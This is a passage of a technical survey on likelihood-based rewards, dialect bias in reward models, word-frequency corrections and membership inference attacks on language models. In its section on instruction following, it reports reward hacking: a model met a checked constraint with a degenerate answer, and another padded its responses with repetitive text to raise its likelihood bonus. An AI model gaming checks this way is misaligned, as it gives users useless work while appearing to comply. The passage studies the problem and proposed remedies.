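| RLPR | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Log-probability | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Under VeriFree, the rare wording makes the difference between the two rewards 50 times smaller, so the model learns little from that question unless the training algorithm rescales rewards within each question, as some do. With log-probability, the rare wording lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. The same is true of RLPR here, because it averages the two tokens' probabilities instead of multiplying them.

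RLPR's baseline is the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens when the model answers without reasoning. Yu and colleagues subtract it to remove what the question and the reference answer contribute on their own, then limit the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the substance token in the example has a probability of 0.1 without reasoning. The baseline is then 0.30 for the common wording and 0.055 for the rare one. With either wording, the good reasoning receives a reward of 0.35 and the poor reasoning 0.05, so the rarity of the wording no longer affects the reward.

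Removing the baseline lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. Replacing the mean with sequence likelihood lowered accuracy much further, to 33.5% on TheoremQA and 34.2% on Minerva. The baseline is the same for every response to a question, so in an algorithm that already subtracts each question's average reward, it should matter only where the limits at 0 and 1 apply.

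None of these designs gives full credit for a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "myocardial infarction" and the reasoning leads the model to "heart attack", most of the probability goes to "heart attack" and the reward is low. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi observe that VeriFree avoids the false positives of model-based checkers but has the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent answers to the references helped only slightly. They cite *DARL* (2026), which found that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

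The reward favours the wording of the reference answers, which need not be the most common wording. VeriFree's update reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely, and also trains the model directly on the text of that answer, weighted by the reward. If all the references are in Standard American English (SAE), a correct answer in African American English (AAE) is a paraphrase and receives a lower reward. If the references were in AAE, the reward would favour AAE, although the model might learn slowly from them at first.

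These rewards track correctness. Yu and colleagues had people judge eight responses to each of 50 general questions. The RLPR reward separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model trained as a checker and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. They ranked each response only against others to the same question, so differences in how rare the reference answers are cannot explain the result.

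### Comparing the reference-answer rewards

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 3 billion parameters with each kind of reward. Two of their datasets had short mathematical answers, and two had long answers that no program could check. These are the results for Llama 3.2 on MATH, a short-answer dataset, and on a collection of proofs. The perplexities are for the reference answers.

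| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Tokens of reasoning before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 42.7% | 13.9 | – | – |
| VeriFree | 44.2% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability, similar to RLPR | 44.0% | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Ordinary training on the answers, without reasoning | 14.4% | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

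On short answers, the rewards produced similar accuracy. Log-probability gave the lowest perplexity because it heavily penalises a model for giving the right answer a probability near zero. As a result, the model spread its probability across more answers. When it sampled its answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, its accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 41.4% for VeriFree.

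VeriFree learned nothing from the proofs because its reward is the product of the answer's token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of one half, the product is about 1 in 10³⁰, so the reward is practically zero regardless of the reasoning. This happens even if every word is common, and rare words lower the reward further.

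The log-probability reward lowered the perplexity of the proofs, but the model almost stopped reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, the reference answer tended to be more probable after shorter reasoning, so the reward would push the model toward shorter reasoning. With so little reasoning left, the training was close to ordinary next-token training and had the same tendency to reproduce the frequencies of its data.

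They conclude that log-probability is the only reward that works well in every setting, but mean token probability did almost as well on the long answers. The only measure of success on those answers was the likelihood of the reference text, so the comparison does not show whether any of the models wrote better proofs.

In *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026), a log-probability reward raised average accuracy on general benchmarks from 34.6% to 36.4% compared with a reward for correct answers, but left it unchanged at 31.5% on mathematics and science. The full method also uses the ratio between each reasoning token's probability when the model can see the correct answer and its probability under the reference model, which cannot see it. A rare word should be improbable in both cases, so the ratio largely cancels the effect of its rarity. With this addition, average accuracy rose to 37.0%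 on general benchmarks and 34.0% on mathematics and science.

### A bonus for likely responses

A reward can also favour likely responses directly. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. A model trained only to pass the check can neglect the request. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number constraint by answering "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Three AI judges gave this answer an average quality score of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

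Bayes' rule suggests a remedy. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The reward uses the checker as a proxy for the first factor, the chance that the response satisfies the constraint, but has no proxy for the second, the likelihood of the response given the request alone. Yoon and colleagues tested adding one. They gave any response that satisfied at least one constraint a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the mean log-likelihood of the response under the reference model. Since exp(ℓ) is 1 divided by the perplexity, the bonus directly rewards low perplexity.

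With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 while rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, with the share of unique two-token sequences falling from 71% to 18%. This happened even though the likelihood bonus was small, at about 0.02 for a log-likelihood of −1.50 and 0.05 for −0.68, compared with a reward of 1 for passing every check.

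This shows that high likelihood is a poor training target, but it provides little evidence about training frequency, because repeated phrases are easy to predict even if their words were rare in training. Yoon and colleagues didn't measure whether the model also switched to more common words.

### CALIF and its likelihood limits

The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the reference model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without. The mean log-likelihood of each answer, given the request alone, sets a limit. The constrained answer usually scores lower and gives the lower limit, ℓ₀, while the unconstrained one gives the upper limit, ℓ₁. A new response with log-likelihood ℓ then earns:

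- the checker's reward alone, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- the checker's reward plus 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the response satisfies at least one constraint
- nothing, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

The lower limit discourages responses that ignore the request, and the upper limit removes the incentive to repeat phrases. The bonus is the same anywhere inside the range, so a response gains nothing by becoming more predictable once it is there. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

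| Training reward | Requests with constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Mean log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and direct bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

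Across five model settings, CALIF raised the average share of requests whose constraints were met from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59, close to the original 4.51. Training on the checker alone raised the share to 44.9%, but quality fell to 2.96. CALIF therefore preserved quality but achieved less than half of checker-only training's gain in meeting constraints. On three other tests of instruction following, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measurements, while checker-only training beat them on 14.

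A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same balance. With β raised from 0.001 to 0.05, checker-only training kept quality at 3.98, but only 23.0% of responses met the constraints, barely more than before training. The penalty keeps all of a model's behavior close to the reference model's, while CALIF lets it change freely within the range.

CALIF could still disadvantage a rare dialect. Its limits come from the reference model's answers, which are probably in SAE even when the user writes in AAE. A good response in AAE could have a log-likelihood below the lower limit and lose the 0.1 bonus, although it would keep the checker's reward. That loss is much smaller than many of the reward differences in the KL example above, but nobody has tested CALIF on dialects.

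### What reward models learn about dialect

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model and train it on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. It could learn to score common language higher, either from its pretraining or from the rankings.

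*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The paper used rules to convert the prompts and responses into AAE, changing both grammar and spelling. Every model was less accurate at picking the better response on the converted text. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher than a response that gave the PIN. For "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the response that gave the PIN higher.

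Either the reward models must have become worse at distinguishing good AAE responses from bad ones, or the conversion must have damaged some of the texts. A preference for common language would not by itself cause this drop, because both responses in each converted pair are in AAE, so a fixed penalty for the dialect would cancel. Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of AAE in preference data partly explains the drop. If so, training frequency affects how well a reward model works, but this is not a direct reward for likely text.

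They also compared the scores of matched responses in the two dialects. All 17 reward models preferred SAE to the rule-based AAE, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six reward models significantly preferred SAE, nine significantly preferred AAE, and two showed no significant preference. Most of these pairs are the tweets from Yang's comparison, where the AAE version nearly always had the higher perplexity. If reward models simply favoured text with a high likelihood under language models, nearly all of them should have preferred the SAE versions.

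Neither set of pairs is ideal. Speakers of AAE had rated text produced by the spelling rules as only moderately natural, so the reward models may have been responding to awkwardness. The human-written pairs are mostly tweets, which don't look much like chatbot responses, and Mire and colleagues scored them with an empty prompt.

Some of the 17 models are language models trained directly on preferences with a method called DPO. They score a response by the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model, so rarity that lowers both probabilities by the same factor cancels out. The three models with "DPO" in their names all scored AAE higher on the human-written pairs and SAE higher on the converted ones, but three models are too few to show that the ratio caused this pattern.

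When the prompt was in rule-based AAE, all 17 reward models scored SAE responses higher than AAE responses. Training with them would therefore push a chatbot to answer AAE speakers in SAE. In the formula for the best policy, this preference adds to the reference model's own. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward for SAE would multiply the odds in its favour by 2.7. It is less clear whether users would object, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

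### Why frequency does not explain the reward scores

Yang gave ten reward models each reasoning question in both dialects with the same correct answer, so only the question's dialect changed. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently on average, but the direction depended on the task. Averaged over the models, scores were 0.43 higher with SAE for algorithm questions, 0.08 higher with AAE for logic and 0.14 higher with AAE for planning, with no significant difference for mathematics. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

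The direction also depended on the model. Of one developer's reward models, the one built on the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured SAE by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAE by 0.19.

Yang then scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?". Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless".

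If reward followed training frequency, SAE should have scored higher in every task and with every model. Likelihood did follow that pattern in the same study, where all nine base models assigned higher surprisal to the AAE questions. The reward scores were not consistently higher for either dialect, so something other than frequency must have determined much of them. Preference training is a plausible source, because it changes what a model scores highly, and people may value different styles in different tasks.

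The single-token result is weaker evidence. "Calculate" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, however common the word is, and Yang did not check whether the dialect-only tokens were rarer in training. Reward scales also differ between models, so a few models with large scores could dominate the raw average. The direction did not change, however, when Yang adjusted for scale.

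Frequency could still be one of several influences on reward scores. A direct test would compare each matched pair's reward gap with its likelihood gap under the language model that the reward model was built from. If the pairs with the largest likelihood gaps also had the largest reward gaps, some of the original model's bias toward likely text probably remained after preference training. Neither study reports this comparison.

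## Subtracting word frequency from a score

The likelihood ratio corrects a score by running a second language model on every text. If the only problem is that some words are rarer than others, a table of token counts may be enough. Linguists use count-based corrections when they compare models' scores with people's judgements of sentences. Privacy researchers use similar corrections to work out whether a model's training data included a particular text.

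### SLOR on two sentences

The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) is a text's log-likelihood minus the sum of its tokens' log priors, divided by the number of tokens N:

SLOR = [ Σ ln p(wᵢ | cᵢ) − Σ ln p(wᵢ) ] / N

Here wᵢ is a token, cᵢ is the text before it and p(wᵢ) is the token's share of a corpus. SLOR is therefore the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the tokens and their contexts. A higher score means the tokens fit their contexts better.

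The sentences "The cook added salt" and "The cook added sumac" differ only in the last word, and sumac is a much rarer seasoning. The numbers below are hypothetical, with each word counted as one token.

| Token | Log prior | Log-probability in context |
|---|---|---|
| The | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| cook | −9.9 | −7.6 |
| added | −8.5 | −3.9 |
| salt | −9.2 | −3.0 |
| sumac | −13.8 | −7.6 |

The salt sentence has a log-likelihood of −16.8 and the sumac sentence −21.4, which gives them perplexities of 67 and 211. The log priors of the words in each sentence add up to −30.6 for salt and −35.2 for sumac. SLOR is (−16.8 + 30.6) / 4 = 3.45 for salt and (−21.4 + 35.2) / 4 = 3.45 for sumac. The scores are equal because "salt" and "sumac" are each about 500 times as likely after "The cook added" as in the corpus overall.

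People who rate how natural a sentence sounds seem to pay little attention to how long it is or how rare its words are, so SLOR should match their ratings better than raw likelihood does. In 2017 Jey Han Lau and colleagues, using older and simpler language models, found that SLOR matched ratings better than several alternatives. Later results are mixed. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR performed poorly with its models. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), SLOR and the plain average log-probability both beat the other scores, but neither separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC above 0.75. The plain average doesn't adjust for word frequency, so much of SLOR's advantage there probably came from dividing by length.

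### Learning how much to subtract

SLOR subtracts the same amount for every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, let the amount vary. Their score, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers:

MORCELA = [ Σ ln p(wᵢ | cᵢ) − β Σ ln p(wᵢ) + γ ] / N

The number β sets how much word frequency to subtract (it is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty). A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. SLOR is the special case where β is 1 and γ is 0. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted β and γ separately for each model. They used regression on 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, rated from 1 to 7 by American English speakers, and tested each fit on sentences left out of it.

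With the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and 0.33 higher than raw log-likelihood's. The gain over SLOR closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between two random halves of the raters. These figures imply correlations of about 0.33 for raw log-likelihood, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA.

Most of the gain over SLOR comes from the length adjustment. Fitting β while leaving γ at 0 hardly helped, whereas fitting γ alone gave nearly the full gain, at least in small models. Dividing by length apparently favours long sentences too much, perhaps because a sentence's opening words have little context and lower the average more when the sentence is short. Fitting β as well was worthwhile for every model except the smallest, by two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters.

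The best β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR subtracts too much. The best β was also generally lower for larger models, and the sumac example shows why. Suppose a larger model has learned more about cooking and gives "sumac" a probability of 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 2,000, while "salt" stays at 1 in 20. SLOR for the sumac sentence rises to 3.85, which is now higher than for the salt sentence. Lowering β from 1 to 0.65 makes the two scores equal again.

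Tjuatja and colleagues checked this explanation on about 100 million tokens of text that the Pythia models had not trained on. They measured how steeply a token's log-probability in context rose with its log prior. The slope was flatter in larger models, and models with flatter slopes generally needed a lower β. This agrees with Oh and colleagues' finding that large models are much better than small ones at predicting rare words. A developer who replaces a small scoring model with a large one should therefore not keep the old correction.

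### Common phrasing that looks like memorisation

A membership inference attack tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Copyright holders can use one to look for their work, and researchers to look for leaked test questions. The simplest attack flags texts with low perplexity, because a model usually predicts a text better after training on it. But a model also predicts common words well, so an unseen text in plain language can look memorised, and a training text full of unusual words can look new. A novelist who writes dialogue in African American English (AAE) might find no sign of their book even though the developer trained on it.

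*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an attack called Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, usually the lowest 20%. It is based on the assumption that an unseen text will contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. Its average AUROC was 0.72, about 7% higher than that of perplexity.

Under Min-K%, rare words still make a text look unseen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an unseen text containing "boys" and "great" and a training text containing "erudite" and "conundrum". The unseen text scores −0.88 and the training text −2.94, so the unseen text looks more like training data.

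### Divergence-based calibration

Their correction, DC-PDD, takes token priors from a large public corpus and gives each token a value:

α(w) = −p(w | c) × ln p(w), limited to a maximum of a

The text's score is the average of α over its tokens, counting only the first occurrence of each. Later occurrences are excluded because a model predicts repeated words easily whether or not it has seen the text. A high score suggests that the text was in the model's training data.

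DC-PDD multiplies by a token-frequency term, whereas SLOR subtracts one. A token with a probability of 0.5 in context has an α of 2.3 if it makes up 1 in 100 tokens of the corpus, and 5.8 if it makes up 1 in 100,000, before the limit applies. A confident prediction of a rare token therefore counts for more than an equally confident prediction of a common one.

But the limit removes most of this difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting a to 0.01, and at that setting both tokens contribute 0.01. The common token reaches the limit at a probability of about 1 in 460 and the rare one at about 1 in 1,150, so a thousandfold difference in frequency changes the required probability by a factor of only 2.5. The score is then close to the share of distinct tokens to which the model assigned more than an extremely low probability.

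The DC-PDD paper's tests suggest that the limit matters more than the frequency correction in some cases. On Chinese patents, DC-PDD with a limit of 0.01 had AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.689 for two models, compared with 0.643 and 0.637 for Min-K%. With a limit of 10, which few tokens would reach, its AUROCs fell to 0.645 and 0.619. On English books, the higher limit worked better.

### Min-K%++ and the shape of the prediction

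Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, corrected Min-K% without using any counts. Their method compares each token's log-probability with the model's other predictions at the same point:

z = [ ln p(w | c) − μ ] / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation of those log-probabilities. μ is also the negative of the predictive entropy. The text's score is the average of its lowest z values, again usually the lowest 20%.

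Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2. Its z is +2 if eight other tokens have 0.1 each, which makes it the most likely token, and −2 if one other token has 0.8. The token would contribute the same amount to perplexity or Min-K% in both cases.

Standardizing the score with μ and σ corrects for how predictable the context is, much as Binoculars does when it detects machine-written text, but it does not correct for how rare a word is. μ and σ are the same whichever word follows "The cook added", so "sumac" still has a much lower z than "salt".

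Zhang and colleagues reported these AUROCs when they introduced DC-PDD. They could not run Min-K%++ on GPT-3 because that method needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

| Texts and model | Perplexity | Min-K% | DC-PDD | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books (BookMIA), GPT-3 | 0.635 | 0.639 | 0.725 | – |
| Chinese patents (PatentMIA), Baichuan-13B | 0.608 | 0.643 | 0.699 | 0.625 |
| Wikipedia (WikiMIA), Pythia-6.9B | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.698 | 0.697 |
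| Wikipedia (WikiMIA), Llama-13B | 0.678 | 0.715 | 0.697 | 0.838 |

Min-K%++ showed larger gains on WikiMIA. Its AUROC on 32-word passages, averaged over five models, was 0.783, compared with 0.678 for Min-K%. With Llama-13B, subtracting μ alone raised the AUROC from 0.680 to 0.773, and dividing by σ as well raised it to 0.848. The gain was much smaller on MIMIR, a harder benchmark that compares the training and test portions of Pythia's corpus. With the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Min-K%++ averaged 0.587 and Min-K% averaged 0.559.

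### Benchmarks that need no model

WikiMIA's training texts are Wikipedia passages about events from before 2017, and its unseen texts are from after the start of 2023. BookMIA and PatentMIA also use newer documents as the unseen texts. A detector can therefore score well by telling old writing from new.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate training texts from other texts without using a language model. On WikiMIA, a simple classifier based on which words a text contained identified 94.7% of the training texts at a false positive rate of 5%. The best published attack, Min-K%++, identified 43.2%. Even a rule based only on the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3%. Such methods beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets they examined, although on some the margin was tiny.

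The attacks may still have detected some memorisation, but these benchmarks cannot show that they did. Some of what the attacks detected may be training frequency. New articles discuss people, products and events that were rare or absent when the developer collected the training data, so their perplexity will be higher than that of older articles that the model has also never seen.

Maini and Suri, in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper* (2025), tested whether DC-PDD removes this effect. They compared recent Wikipedia passages with older ones held out of Pythia's training data. Pythia had trained on neither set, so a true test of membership should have had an AUROC of 0.5. With Pythia-6.9B, DC-PDD reached 0.667 and uncorrected likelihood 0.636, so the correction slightly strengthened the false signal. With a larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B, the correction slightly weakened it (0.637 against 0.656).

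*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a review of about 50 publications, also concludes that mismatched texts inflate accuracy and AUROC. Researchers still use the old benchmarks. In *Gap-K%*, Kwak and Kim (2026) replaced the average in Min-K%++ with the model's most likely token. They reported an average improvement of 2.4 percentage points on WikiMIA, but only 0.7 points on the Wikipedia part of MIMIR with the largest Pythia model.

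### Results on matched texts

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the mismatch by using the order of Pythia's training data. Because Pythia's developers had shuffled the data, passages from before and after a given step should differ only by chance. Wang and colleagues took the model at step 97,000 and compared passages it had already been trained on with passages it had not yet reached. Classifiers without access to the model could not tell the two sets apart. Neither could any of six published attacks, including Min-K% and Min-K%++, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUROCs had standard errors of about 0.013, so the tests could have missed a true AUROC of 0.52.

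Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found more signal in the larger OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They matched training and unseen texts on word frequency and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier given only the words then did no better than chance. The table also includes Maini and Suri's test on Wikipedia passages from the training and validation portions of Pythia's corpus.

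| Test | Perplexity | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | DC-PDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, all training stages | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Shi and colleagues, initial training only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | – |
| Maini and Suri, Pythia-6.9B | 0.53 | – | – | 0.54 |

DC-PDD's advantage over perplexity shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.05 in these tests. On data from the initial training stage, it did best of the 14 attacks Shi and colleagues tested that need no labelled examples. Min-K%++ did worse than Min-K%, the method it was meant to improve, and Shi and colleagues suggest that its adjustment removes part of the evidence of membership. The higher averages over all stages come mainly from curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than any other data.

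When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts, the results changed unpredictably. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of another attack that adjusts for how well a text compresses fell by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. The AUROCs of DC-PDD and Min-K%++ changed by at most 0.16, less than those of the other eight likelihood-based attacks, so their corrections may partly protect against mismatched texts.

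A correction that takes much more compute suggests there may be little signal to find. For each attack, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of documents. The attack then compared a text's score with its scores under reference models that had and had not seen it, which holds the text's word frequencies, dialect and difficulty constant. When models saw each text once, as is typical in training, the AUROC stayed below 0.70 and was 0.55 for the largest model, which had about 1 billion parameters. It reached 0.74 for a small model that saw each text twice.

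### Dialect grammar that the counts miss

Subtracting token priors corrects for rare words but not for rare combinations of common words. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 1 in 10 after "He" and "be" 1 in 10,000, while "is" makes up 1 in 100 tokens in the corpus and "be" 1 in 200. The surprisal of "be" is then 6.9 nats higher than that of "is". Subtracting the log priors removes the 0.7 nats due to word frequency and leaves 6.2. The writer of "He be driving his grandmother to church" would still receive about nine tenths of the penalty for "be".

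The correction should work better for dialect vocabulary and spelling. If "buildin'" fits its context as well as "building" does, SLOR cancels the difference in their frequencies. But a poorly trained model may not have learned where "buildin'" fits, in which case the word's low PMI remains in the score.

Another problem with MORCELA is that its correction depends on who supplies the ratings it learns from. Speakers of Standard American English (SAE) may rate habitual "be" as unnatural, and a correction that improves agreement with them would not be fairer to people who use that form.

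### Where the counts come from

The best source of token priors is the model's own training data, split by its own tokeniser. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) used this source when comparing models trained on altered versions of a corpus, so that differences in word frequency between the versions could not explain the results. Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers usually have to estimate the priors.

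*Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) used Wikipedia word counts to compute SLOR for GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models. But OPT's training data also included Reddit posts, where informal words are much more common than in an encyclopedia. If a word is ten times as common in the training data as in the corpus used for counting, the counts underestimate its frequency, which raises its score by 2.3 nats. In a 20-token sentence, one such word raises the average score per token by 0.12 nats.

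Tjuatja and colleagues instead estimated OPT's token priors from text generated by its 30-billion-parameter version. This keeps the counts and the probabilities within one model family, as Hopton and colleagues recommend. However, generated text can also have odd proportions, as the text Hopton and colleagues generated with mGPT did.

DC-PDD seems less sensitive to the choice of corpus. With Pythia-6.9B, its AUROC was 0.698 using counts from 10 gigabytes of general web text and 0.688 using counts from the same amount of legal text. The low limit on α may explain this, since at 0.01 the priors hardly affect the score. The result is therefore weak evidence that SLOR would be equally robust.

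### When rarity is part of the target

Subtracting word frequency can also remove information that is useful for detection. In Momen and Zarrieß's metaphor task, word rarity alone identified novel metaphors better than surprisal did, so a corrected score would lose the most useful part of the signal. A bank might also want its support system to detect a message about an obscure chemical. If the chemical's name fits its sentence well, SLOR would give the message an ordinary score, although the rare word was the best sign that the message had nothing to do with banking.

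SLOR should still detect random gibberish. The tokens in gibberish are about as improbable in context as they are overall, or more so, so its SLOR is near or below zero, whereas the two sentences about the cook scored 3.45. SLOR might therefore work better for flagging unreadable attack strings than for flagging unusual subjects.

None of these studies tested SLOR, MORCELA, DC-PDD or Min-K%++ on matched dialect pairs or in a safety filter. MORCELA relied on ratings of sentences from a linguistics journal, and the tests of membership inference did not compare error rates between dialects. A first test would take little work, because Yang's tweet pairs already exist and SLOR needs only one model and a table of word counts. If most of the 1.06-nat gap remained after applying SLOR, word frequency could not be the gap's main cause.

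## Testing a score and setting its threshold by group

Suppose a bank's support system flags messages with high surprisal as possible attacks, and staff suspect it flags some customers for their dialect. They can check this in five steps: label a sample of messages independently, compare error rates between groups, use regression to separate possible causes, repeat the comparison on matched pairs, and repeat it with a second scoring model. If they find a problem, they can correct the score or give each group its own threshold.

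### Labels and error rates

The labels have to come from somewhere other than the score. If the bank counted every message its filter had blocked as an attack, the filter would look perfect. People should label the messages without seeing the scores, and some of the people labelling messages in African American English (AAE) should speak it. Their labels can still have the same bias as the score, as when crowd workers rated rare words as novel metaphors. For detectors of machine-written text, the date of a text is a safer basis for a label than a person's judgement, which is why Park and colleagues used manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

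The bank then compares false positive rates between dialects and sources at the threshold it uses, because these rates can change greatly with the threshold. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, one detector of machine-written text flagged 40% of formal essays by native English speakers at a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of machine-written text from a familiar domain, it flagged 5.5% of them.

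The texts used to set a threshold shouldn't also be used to check it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) splits its human-written documents in half, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the first half's scores and measures the false positive rate on the second.

Small samples make low rates hard to measure. If the true rate is 1%, the bank should expect two flags among 200 harmless messages, and the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 200), or 0.7 percentage points. Two flags are compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The bank needs about 280 harmless messages per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 5%, and about 2,300 per group for rates of 1% and 2%.

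If the rates are equal, a difference in average perplexity does not harm these groups at this threshold. Unequal rates could still result from message length, tokenisation or subject matter.

### Regression on the possible causes

A regression estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same:

mean surprisal = a + b₁ × attack + b₂ × log count + b₃ × length + b₄ × tokens per word + b₅ × dialect

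"Attack" is 1 for messages labelled as attacks and 0 for the rest, and "dialect" is 1 for AAE and 0 for Standard American English (SAE). "Log count" is the logarithm of each word's count in the training data, averaged over the words in the message. The bank should fit the equation first without log count and then with it.

If b₁ falls close to zero when the counts are added, the filter was detecting attacks mainly by their rare words. If b₅ falls close to zero, rare words account for the dialect gap. If b₅ hardly changes, the gap has another source. That source could still be rare grammar, because single-word counts miss the rarity of "He be driving". Adding counts of two- and three-word sequences would test whether it is.

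Tests should control for text length because short texts tend to score higher. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) controlled for length in their regressions and limited one of their main charts to texts of 250 to 350 characters. Tokens per word matter more in some languages than in others. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) found that Llama 2's tokeniser used 18% more tokens per word for Italian dialects than for standard Italian, but only 6% more for German dialects and under 1% more for Arabic ones.

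The coefficients are harder to interpret when the factors overlap. Attack strings made of gibberish will have counts near zero, so the regression may be unable to separate the effect of being an attack from the effect of being rare. Tokenisers also split rare words more often, so the regression may divide a shared effect arbitrarily between b₂ and b₄. The regression can show that training counts are a plausible explanation, but not that they are the cause.

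### Counting text in a training corpus

The regression needs counts from corpora of many terabytes, which are too large to read through for every query. In 2024, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released Infini-gram, a search engine that counts strings of any length in trillions of tokens. It uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the positions where "he be driving" starts are next to each other in this list, so finding the first and the last gives the count.

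That index takes up about six times as much space as the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, reduced this to 44% of the corpus with a compressed index that geneticists already used for DNA. A search narrows down the sorted list one character at a time, starting from the end of the query, so search time depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes less than half a second. Anyone can search 46 terabytes of text through a web page or an API, including the Pile (the corpus behind Pythia), the DCLM web corpus and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

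Raw counts need checking because they can include unintended matches. The newer tool matches characters, not words, so a search for "he be driving" also finds "she be driving" unless the query starts with a space. The search also finds "Should he be driving at his age?", which is SAE. The tool can retrieve the matching documents, so an auditor can read a sample and estimate how many matches are AAE.

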